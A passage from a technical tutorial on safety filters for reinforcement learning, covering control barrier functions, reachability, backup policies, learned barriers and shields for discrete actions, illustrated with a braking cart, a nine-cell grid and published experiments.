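The discrete condition gives nearly the same answer. From 10 m and 6 m/s, the margin after one step is 4.9 − 0.155u − 0.00125u², and 90% of the present margin is 4.95, so u can be at most −0.32. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) sets up the discrete filter in the same way as the continuous one, choosing the permitted action closest to the nominal one. Unlike the continuous problem, though, the discrete one is not a quadratic program, because its constraint contains a u² term. This hardly matters for a cart, where u is a single number, but on a robot with many joints it can make the problem too slow to solve in real time. For this reason, engineers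 still mostly run the continuous condition on a digital controller, as Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) find in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*.

### Actions that reach the constraint too late

If the designer had kept h = d, the margin would change at the rate ḣ = −v. The acceleration does not appear in this rate, so the quadratic program would contain a constraint that its choice of acceleration could not affect. The relative degree of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears. It is 2 for h = d because acceleration changes the distance only by changing the speed.

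One way out is to fold the speed into the barrier, as the stopping distance does. This requires knowing the best recovery manoeuvre. A higher-order barrier is a recipe that works without that knowledge. The designer forms a second function,

h₁ = ḣ + α₁h,

and applies the usual condition to it: ḣ₁ ≥ −α₂h₁. As long as h₁ is non-negative, ḣ ≥ −α₁h, so h stays non-negative too. For higher relative degrees, the designer repeats the step. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) gives conditions under which the resulting quadratic program keeps the system in the set where h and all the intermediate functions are non-negative.

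For the cart, h₁ = α₁d − v. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the condition works out as u ≤ d − 2v, so at 10 m and 6 m/s the filter would demand braking at 2 m/s². The recipe never used the fact that the brakes stop at 4 m/s², and this causes trouble in both directions:

- At 10 m and 10 m/s, h₁ is zero, so the state counts as safe. But the cart needs 12.5 m to stop.
- At 8 m and 7 m/s, the condition demands braking at 6 m/s², which the cart cannot deliver, so the program has no solution. Yet full braking would stop the cart in 6.1 m.
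- At 1 m and 2 m/s, h₁ is negative, so the state counts as unsafe. The cart needs only half a metre.

The designer can fix this by making α₁ smaller. If the cart never exceeds 10 m/s, then α₁ = 0.4 works, because the condition never requires braking harder than 4 m/s². However, the cart may then travel at 10 m/s only when it is at least 25 m away, which is twice its stopping distance.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* warns that its construction for higher relative degrees may fail when actions are bounded, and the general case was still an open question in 2016. Its adaptive cruise control example shows how much the bounds matter even when the relative degree is 1. The first barrier was the gap to the car in front minus 1.8 times the car's own speed in metres per second, based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half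 the speed in km/h. This barrier is valid if wheel force is unlimited, and the simulated car kept its distance, but it exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration to do so. The second barrier added the distance needed to slow down within those limits, much like the cart's v²/8.

A system's actuators can also first appear in different derivatives of the constrained quantity. Thrust appears in a lower derivative of a quadrotor's altitude than rotation does, so the higher-order condition includes only thrust. The barrier filter in the loop test by Yun and colleagues therefore could not tilt the aircraft away from the ceiling.

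### Actions that briefly have no effect

Even with a barrier that includes the speed, the filter doesn't restrict the action when the cart is standing still. Both terms in ḣ = −v − (v/4)u are multiplied by v, so at v = 0 the condition becomes 0 ≥ −αh, which is true for every u.

In continuous time this does no harm, because the filter takes effect again as soon as the cart starts to move. If the filter checks only every 0.1 s, the cart can crash. For example, if the cart is standing 3 cm from the wall and the policy proposes full acceleration, the filter allows it. At the next check the cart is 1 cm from the wall and moving at 0.4 m/s, but it needs 2 cm to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.28 m/s, even though the filter solved its problem correctly at every check.

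Brunke and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation based on data from a real quadrotor. Their safe set was an ellipse in position and velocity, and the action dropped out wherever the velocity was zero. The nominal action was a constant, and the filter ran every millisecond. The state left the safe set anyway, after passing through the states where the filter had no effect. They propose three remedies and validated them in simulation and on a real quadrotor:

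- Add a term to the objective that pulls the executed action towards a known safe controller as the action's influence on h fades.
- Shift or rotate the safe set so that the blind spot falls where the policy is already known to behave well.
- Replace the curved set with one bounded by several flat faces, chosen so that the action always influences each of them.

For the cart, the discrete condition removes the blind spot because it is evaluated at the state after the acceleration is applied. From rest at 3 cm, full acceleration would make the next margin −1 cm, so the filter rejects it. With η = 0.1, the largest acceleration the filter accepts there is about 0.5 m/s².

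### What happens between two checks

The discrete condition also has a gap, because it does not constrain the state between steps. Suppose the cart is 2 mm from the wall, approaching at 0.1 m/s, and the executed action is braking at 2 m/s². The cart needs 2.5 mm to stop, so it reaches the wall about 0.03 s into the step. At the next check it is 2 mm away again and moving backwards, so both checks pass.

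Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close the gap with a margin. If M is a bound on how strongly ḣ can accelerate downwards during a step of length T, the filter requires, at the moment of the check,

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½TM, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

At a time τ into the step, h is then at least (1 − γτ/T)h(now) + ½Mτ(T − τ). Both terms are non-negative for τ between 0 and T, so h stays non-negative throughout the step. The proof covers continuous motion under a controller that acts only at sampled times, and the condition is still linear in u. The margin is less than half of what an earlier method required. In two simulations, a wheeled vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft reorienting, the new methods completed missions on which the earlier one failed.

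For the cart, M is 8 m/s², reached under full acceleration, so with T = 0.1 s the extra term is 0.4 m/s. If γ/T is 1 per second, an approaching cart can meet the condition only when h is at least 0.4 m. Closer than that, the filter has no solution and falls back on full braking. Checking every 0.01 s instead reduces that minimum to 0.04 m, so a faster control loop is often the easiest way to make a barrier less restrictive.

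*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) combines the two ideas. The filter predicts the next state, as in the discrete condition, and adds a margin proportional to the sampling period. This keeps the system safe at all times and removes the need to work out the relative degree.

### Computing the barrier by reachability

The cart has a formula because full braking is obviously its best way to avoid a wall. Nobody can write down the best recovery for a tumbling quadrotor in the same way. Reachability analysis computes it instead. Let ℓ(x) measure how far a state is from the unsafe set, with negative values inside it, and let B(x) be the smallest ℓ that the system will encounter from x onwards if it acts as well as possible. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, write the step-by-step version as

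B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(next x) }.

A state is safe if it is outside the unsafe set now and some action leads to another safe state. A program starts from B = ℓ and applies this rule over a grid of states until the values stop changing. The states with B ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set, and B serves as its barrier. For the cart, ℓ is the distance d, and the closest approach under full braking is d − v²/8, so the computation returns the barrier that the designer found by hand.

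The guarantee is proved for the modelled system, apart from the grid's numerical error, but the grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, it has a million points for three variables, a trillion for six and 10²⁰ for ten, the number in a quadrotor model with position, velocity and orientation. At four bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid already fills 4 terabytes, so the method stops being practical at roughly six dimensions. Sum-of-squares optimisation instead searches for a polynomial barrier together with a proof that it is valid. Yun and colleagues note that this method also scales poorly and that the safe sets it finds are often much smaller than the largest possible one.

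### Backup policies

A backup policy avoids the grid because the designer uses one recovery manoeuvre instead of computing the best one. The designer needs a small base set that is known to be control-invariant, such as hovering in place, and a policy that steers towards it. The larger set consists of every state from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without entering the unsafe set. This set is control-invariant by construction, since following the backup policy is always an option. The filter doesn't need to store the set, because it can check whether the current state belongs to it by simulating the backup policy from that state.

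For the cart, the base set contains the states where it is stopped short of the wall, and the backup policy is to brake. If T is long enough for the cart to stop, braking at the full 4 m/s² gives the safe set d ≥ v²/8 again, while braking at 2 m/s² gives d ≥ v²/4. At 6 m/s, the cart needs 4.5 m under the first policy and 9 m under the second. Both policies are safe, but the one that brakes more gently makes the filter more restrictive.

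The approach also deals with the obstacles above. The backup policy uses only actions the machine can deliver, so actuator limits cannot make the filter infeasible. The current action affects the whole simulated recovery, so under mild conditions it appears in the new constraint whatever the relative degree of the original constraint. For digital controllers, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) has the simulated backup policy act at the same sampled times as the real one, which keeps the set control-invariant for the sampled system.

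In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) build a filter from several hand-designed backup policies and use reinforcement learning to train another, to enlarge the safe set. The construction provably guarantees safety during training, regardless of the learned policy's quality. They demonstrate it on an inverted pendulum, a system small enough for a grid.

### A learned recovery for ten state variables

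PS2-RL, which Yun and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the same idea to a quadrotor with ten state variables. The method works in two phases.

The first phase builds the backup policy. Near a steady condition, such as level driving at constant speed, a simple linear controller keeps the system in a small ellipsoid, and standard methods can certify this. Outside the ellipsoid, a neural network controls the system. Its training signal is βᴺ if it reaches the ellipsoid safely in N steps and 0 if it does not, where β is between 0 and 1. The network therefore learns to arrive safely and, among safe routes, to prefer quicker ones. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network.

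The network doesn't need to be verified, because the filter simulates it from the current state at every time step, and a state from which the simulated recovery fails is not in the set. A badly trained network makes the set smaller but not unsafe.

The second phase trains the policy for the actual task, with the filter as its last layer. To find the permitted actions, the filter computes how a small change in the current state would shift each point of the simulated recovery. Each point gives one linear constraint on the action in a quadratic program. For the quadrotor there are 110 constraints: 101 for the points along the recovery, one for arriving in the ellipsoid and eight for the limits on the four inputs. The backup policy's action always satisfies them.

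Yun and colleagues prove that every policy passed through this layer is safe, even an untrained one, if the model is exact and the episode starts in the set. They also prove that a large enough network with this layer can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the constraints. The layer may still exclude the best safe policy overall, if that policy visits states from which the learned recovery fails.

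A second version of PS2-RL, with a hand-designed recovery, was also free of violations in the lane and loop tests. Comparing the two shows how much the learned recovery contributed:

| | Hand-designed recovery | Learned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Safe episodes, both tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Lane: size of the recoverable region | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Lane: sideways tracking error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Loop: recoverable share of relevant states | 60% | 84% |
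| Loop: the same, near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Loop: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Only performance improves, as the theory predicts. The lane task has only three state variables, so the learned set could also be compared with the largest control-invariant set, computed by reachability analysis. With more time allowed for recovery, the learned set covered 98% of the largest set on the slice examined.

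Model predictive shielding, another backup-based method, was less reliable. Although it had more time to recover than PS2-RL, 2.2% of its lane-keeping episodes were unsafe, with a worst excursion of 0.67 m. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations to running the method at sampled times.

Removing the filter from the trained quadrotor policy left no safe episodes. Adding the filter only after training restored full safety, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than with the filter in place throughout.

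The method requires a moderate amount of computation. On one graphics processor from 2017, the quadrotor's recovery network took 40 minutes to train and the task policy took about 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls to the ceiling raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but increased the time per decision by only about a third, and every episode was still safe. The computation needed to simulate the recovery grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the computation needed for a grid.

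The proof requires a deterministic model whose equations the program can differentiate. There was no hardware test, and the simulated vehicles followed the model exactly, so the 100% in the table confirms only that the implementation matches the theorem.

### Barriers learned from data

Without a reliable dynamics model, the barrier has to be learned from data, and the guarantees are weaker. Most early methods for learning neural barriers still required an accurate model. V-OCBF, by Tayal and colleagues, does not. It learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state x, an action and the next state x′. This suits systems for which trial and error is too dangerous but logs already exist.

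V-OCBF starts from the reachability rule, but the maximum over actions is a problem. The data contain only the actions that somebody took, and a network's estimate for any other action is a guess. So the network B learns from the target

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), B(x′) },

which uses only the recorded next state. The factor γ, just below 1, rules out useless solutions such as a network that returns the same very low number everywhere. If the network fitted the average of these targets, it would learn how safe each state was under the recorded behaviour, including the mistakes. The training therefore penalises estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high. This pushes B towards the best outcomes in the data without trusting any single lucky one. It is a compromise, though, because an estimate that leans towards good outcomes can also overstate the margin.

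The filter still needs f and g to run the quadratic program, so a second network learns them from the same data. The experiments support keeping this network out of the barrier's training. In a simulated task where a vehicle has to avoid an obstacle, the team tested each method on 500 episodes with each of five random seeds. A policy that imitated the data was safe in 48.9% of episodes. The V-OCBF filter raised this to 98.3%, compared with 94.6% when the learned dynamics were also used to train the barrier and 99.5% when the quadratic program used the true dynamics. The best competing method, which has no filter, reached 95.8%. On five simulated walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, V-OCBF had the fewest violations of all the methods tested.

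These results are empirical, since the proof covers only an ideal case in which the barrier and the derivatives are exact. Tayal and colleagues say that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate. An unsafe rate of 1.7% is a large improvement on 51%, but it is still about one crash in 60 episodes.

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) assume even less prior knowledge, as their agent starts without knowing the dynamics or the unsafe set. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the agent learns a barrier and a model of the dynamics that includes random disturbances while it operates. The controller plans several steps ahead and discards plans in which the expected value of h falls too fast.

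A condition on the expected value of h cannot rule out a violation when disturbances are random, so the result is a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The paper's new bound can be much tighter than the older bound it builds on. Suppose h ranges from −1 to 1 and starts at 0.8, its expected value is not allowed to fall, and Gaussian disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.02 shift it at each step. Over 100 steps, the older bound, which uses only the range of h, is 33%, and the new bound is about 0.6%. If the expected value is allowed to fall by 1% per step, the new bound rises to about 19%.

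The proof of the bound assumes that the true system satisfies the condition on h. The controller can check this condition only on its learned model, so the method's advantage over the baselines in simulation is again an empirical result.

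## Building a shield for discrete actions

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions and its environment has finitely many states, a program can work out in advance which actions are acceptable in each state and store them in a table. The filter then only has to look up the answer, whereas a barrier filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. To compute the table, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the finite model and the safety rule into a game and work backwards from the positions where the agent cannot avoid breaking the rule.

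### From a water tank to a game

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres as its running example. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn which water levels keep energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first writes the finite model, called an abstraction. It leaves out everything irrelevant to safety, including the heater's energy use, and keeps the water level, the valve and the possible flows. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre per second. An abstraction is sound if it includes everything the real tank can do. It may also include things that never happen, which makes the shield more cautious but no less safe.

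The designer then writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Two parts of the tank's rule are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). A third concerns the valve:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A fourth part applies the same rule to opening.

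A standard algorithm turns the formula into a safety automaton, a state machine that processes events step by step and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. The tank's rule can't be expressed as a list of forbidden water levels, because closing the valve at 50 litres is fine three seconds after it opened but not one second after. The automaton's other states therefore serve as memory, recording how recently the valve changed.

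Each position in the game combines a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, which gives 602 positions for the tank. The environment picks the flows, the agent picks the valve setting, and the agent wins if it never reaches the error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case. An action counts as safe only if every flow that the abstraction permits leads to a position from which the agent can still win.

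The resulting shield enforces two limits that the rule doesn't state. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve stays open for three seconds and can add 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres once the valve closes.

If the real tank does something that the abstraction excludes, such as springing a leak, the game counts the position as a win for the agent. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the event does reveal that the abstraction is wrong.

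### A nine-cell grid worked by hand

The backward computation is easiest to follow on a small grid. A robot starts at A and has to reach the goal. At each step it must move one cell right or down without leaving the grid.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C |
| D | S (slippery) | E |
| F | Pit | Goal |

On the slippery cell S, the robot may slide down no matter which action it chose. The rule, G(not in the pit), needs no memory, so the positions in the game are just the cells.

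The computation starts with W₀, the set of all cells except the pit, and then repeats one step:

Wₖ₊₁ = the cells in Wₖ where at least one action has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ.

The goal always stays in the set, because the robot stops there.

- Round 1 removes F and S. The only move from F is into the pit. From S, moving down enters the pit, and moving right may end there too.
- Round 2 removes D, whose two moves lead to S and F.
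- Round 3 removes nothing, so the computation stops.

The remaining cells, A, B, C, E and the goal, form the winning region, which is the finite version of the largest control-invariant set. The shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in this region. It therefore allows the robot to move only right at A and B. At C and E, down is the only available action.

D is neither slippery nor next to the pit, so a filter that looked only one step ahead would let the robot into D and then into S, where the filter would have no action left to approve. The cart 1 m from the wall was in the same situation.

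If the robot could also wait, D and F would stay in the winning region. Because the rule covers only the pit, the shield would then let the robot walk down to F, where it would be safe forever but could never reach the goal.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in 2 seconds for a somewhat larger 9 × 9 grid, where the robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. They also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next.

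### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. In a policy network, this list is applied as an action mask. The network computes a score zᵢ for each action i, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The mask sets the score of each blocked action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero.

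Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the second action is still 1.5 times as likely as the third. If the policy puts all its probability on blocked actions, the sum is zero and the division fails. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by choosing uniformly among the allowed actions.

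A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The designer chooses the replacement. If the third action in the example is braking, and the shield brakes whenever the agent chooses the first action, the executed probabilities are 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also suggest the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

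Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while post-shields work with any algorithm and with policies already trained without a shield.

### Allowing a small risk

A hard mask blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, even if the chance of that is tiny. The shield for the nine-cell grid would be the same if the robot slid on S only once in a million visits. In a warehouse where other vehicles move unpredictably, almost every action carries some risk of a collision, so the backward computation might remove every state.

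Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed allowing some risk instead. Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A program called a model checker then computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. If the robot slides on S 10% of the time, moving down from B has a risk of 0.1, because the best it can do on S is to move right.

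Pranger and Könighofer allow an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold. If no action qualifies, their shield allows the least risky ones. In the grid, a threshold of 0.05 gives the same shield as the hard mask, and a threshold of 0.15 also allows the route through S. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available, and allow it if δ · risk(s, a) is no greater than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 2% where the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 80% where it has a risk of 40%.

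These risks add up over a run, as with any guarantee that holds only per step. If each step has a probability p of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in N steps is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each step carries the permitted 0.001 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
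|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0 (hard mask) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures describe a policy that uses its full allowance at every step. A policy that seldom goes near danger does better, but the shield does not guarantee that the policy will keep its distance.

The thresholds have another weakness, because the risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. Jansen and colleagues warned that a run of bad choices could still lead to a violation with high probability. Heck and colleagues give an example with three hazards in a row. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails 10% of the time, and at the third it faces a 10% risk whatever it does. The risky action at the first hazard has a computed risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, since the calculation assumes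 a safe choice at the second. The risky action at the second hazard also has a computed risk of 0.19. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield allows both, and an agent that takes both faces a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

No choice of threshold fully solves this. Heck and colleagues prove that, when the permitted total risk is strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. In their example, the permitted total risk is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that is certain to fail. A policy that takes the failing action in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When a policy proposes the failing action in the left room, the shield has no information about what that policy would have done in the right one. Blocking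 the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both rooms would let through the policy that always fails.

A shield can still enforce the total limit if it also rules out some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider choices from recorded runs one at a time, adding each only if the worst-case total stays within the limit. The resulting shields are provably safe under the model and more permissive than the simplest safe alternative, but building a permissive one can take many recorded choices.

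### Shielding a whole course of action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reweights actions instead of masking them. It multiplies each action's probability by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then scales the results to add up to 1. With the policy from before, suppose the first action is 20% likely to be safe and the other two are certain to be. The products are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the new probabilities are about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.33. With a hard mask, the agent would never take the first action, but with reweighting it still does so one time in six. Reweighting leaves the policy unchanged if all the actions are equally likely to be safe.

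This method needs only rules about the next step, not a full model of the environment, and so it can react too late. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the same reweighting to options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. Their agent drives through a simulated city and has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. The safety of an option o is

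P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · …],

where s₀ = s and the product covers every step until the option ends. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is therefore about 90% safe. A neural network learns to estimate this value from the one-step safety probabilities.

On the stochastic map, a 23 × 23 grid, the agent is forced to repeat its previous move 30% of the time. Pedestrians block the shortest route in about half of the episodes. A step-level shield detects pedestrians only in the four neighbouring cells, so when it makes the agent turn away, there may still be a 30% chance that the agent will drive into them. An option-level shield can steer the agent away from the blocked road at the previous intersection.

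Ascari and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. Step-level and option-level shielding both reached nearly optimal returns on this map, but option-level shielding had 75% fewer violations when the network learned during training and 98% fewer when it was trained beforehand. The option-level shield also had at least 79% fewer violations than option-based agents trained with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier, so planning with options does not fully explain the reduction. On a larger map, the step-level agent never learned to reach the goal, so its low number of violations is little evidence of effective shielding.

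The method is a "shield" only in a loose sense, because its safety estimates come from a learned network and it reduces violations without ruling them out. The tests used perfectly accurate rules and sensor readings. Pretraining the network also requires a separate data collection phase.

### State explosion

The number of states in a model is the product of the number of values each variable can take. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player and four ghosts in a maze of 250 squares can be arranged in 250⁵ ways, or about 10¹². Each dot doubles the total because it may or may not have been eaten. Jansen and colleagues put one full model of the game at about 10⁵⁰ states.

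The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, so the team left them out of the model, reducing it to about 10¹² states. They then looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and divided the computation into many models of about a million states each. The table shows how often the player won during 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
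|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked ten steps ahead, which did not stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. It still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340.

Another way to save work is to analyse only the situations that come up. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute the shield for the next junction while the agent is on its way there. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and 20 steps took up to 3 seconds. With a 15-step shield, the agent won about 96% of its games after training, compared with 54% without one.

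### Making the abstraction sound

For a continuous system, the designer also has to divide the states into finitely many cells. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, February 2026) does this for a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, divided into about 10,000 cells, which is only about ten intervals per variable if each is divided evenly. The agent chooses among 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to air pressure, structural load, heating and Mach number.

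The mask comes from the same backward computation as in the nine-cell grid. The computation removes cells from which every action breaks a hard limit or leads to a removed cell, and the mask then blocks actions that lead to removed cells. The published results show one simulated flight, which starts with the flight-path angle outside its desired range and recovers without breaking a hard limit. They don't include a count of violations over many flights or a comparison with another method.

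The computation tests each action from a single representative point in each cell, which is not enough for a sound abstraction. For example, a cell might cover distances from 3 to 4 m and speeds from 4 to 5 m/s. At its centre, the cart is 3.5 m from the wall at 4.5 m/s and needs about 2.5 m to stop, so the cell appears safe. But in one corner, the cart is 3 m away at 5 m/s and needs 3.1 m, so it hits the wall. A sound abstraction has to include the outcomes from every point in the cell, which makes the shield more cautious. Smaller cells reduce this caution but bring back the state explosion.

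### What has kept shields out of practice

In a June 2026 paper, Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields to two practical barriers, one of which is software. As far as they know, their own program, Tempest, is the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. It runs from the command line, whereas most reinforcement learning research uses Python, so researchers had to extract the table of allowed actions and connect it to their training code themselves. The new toolchain, TempestPy, computes the shield from within Python and applies it as a wrapper around the standard Gymnasium interface.

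The other obstacle is writing the model, which requires a specialised language that few reinforcement learning researchers know. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step only for a family of grid worlds. For other environments, the designer has to write both the model and a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. A mistake in that function makes the shield look up the wrong state, even if the model is correct.

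They tested the toolchain on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent slips with probability 0.1. Averaged over five runs, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and few violations. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. TempestPy still stores every state individually, which limits it to small models.

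Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, also object to the human effort that shields require. In their method, the designer lists unsafe actions directly, without a model or advance computation. But they limit their analysis to deterministic environments, and someone still has to recognise which actions are unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues think some knowledge of this kind is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state.

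More recent work tries to obtain that knowledge from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a small shield and uses data to propose a larger one, which replaces the first only if it passes a separate certification step.

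## Training a policy with the filter in place

With a filter running, the rewards depend on the executed actions, which may differ from the ones the policy proposed. Training this way requires deciding how the filter changes an unsafe action, when it runs, and which of the two actions the learning algorithm records. If the filter is sound, these choices don't affect safety while the filter is on, but a poor choice can stop the policy from learning anything.

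### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies filters by whether they replace an unsafe action, project it or mask it in advance. In the earlier example of the cart 4 m from the wall at 5 m/s, accelerations above about +2.8 m/s² are unsafe. If the policy proposes +4, a replacement filter substitutes full braking or a random safe action, and a projection filter reduces the acceleration to +2.8. Masking prevents the policy from choosing +4 at all.

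Replacement is the least demanding method, requiring only a test of whether the proposed action is safe and one action known to be safe. Projection also requires a distance between actions, and there may be no sensible way to define one between "turn left" and "open the valve". Masking requires the whole safe set to be known before the policy chooses an action.

Masking is simple for a list of actions and harder for a continuous range. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, cut off the policy's probability density outside the safe set C and scale up the rest:

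π_safe(u | x) = π(u | x) / π(C | x) for u in C, and 0 otherwise,

where π(C | x) is the probability that the original policy picks a safe action in state x. A program can sample from this by drawing from the original policy until a safe action comes up. If only 1% of the policy's probability is on safe actions, that takes 100 draws on average. When the safe set is an interval, as for the cart, a Beta distribution stretched over the interval avoids the repeated draws.

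The convergence proof for this method assumes that the set of safe actions never shrinks below some minimum size. A least restrictive filter breaks that assumption. When the cart is exactly its stopping distance from the wall, full braking is the only safe action, so the policy has no range of actions to sample from.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms. All three were safe, and replacement performed best on average despite being the simplest. Penalising the agent each time the filter acted improved the results further. Both tasks are small stabilisation problems, where a fallback that steers back to a safe resting state already achieves much of the goal, and this may have helped replacement.

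### Filtering from the start or only afterwards

The easiest plan is to train the policy in a simulator without a filter and add one at deployment, but the policy will have learned to control a system that behaves differently from the filtered one.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect of filtering during training on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5% inside the figure, so perfect tracking would have violated them. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead to check that the quadrotor can still reach a set of states known to be safe. They trained each version with the PPO algorithm on five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

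During training with the filter, the reward also included a correction penalty equal to a weight times the squared distance between the nominal and executed actions. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
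| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

Adding the filter after training cut the first policy's return from 222 to 200. One cause of such losses is chattering, in which the filter repeatedly corrects a policy that keeps pushing against a limit. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 gave a return of 214, and the motor commands changed less than half as fast.

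The improvement in return is modest. A policy trained with a simple violation penalty reached 210 under the same filter, and the spread across seeds and starting states was about 14. Training violations changed much more, falling from most steps to about one in 450. The remaining violations came from slack that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed so that the filter would always have a solution.

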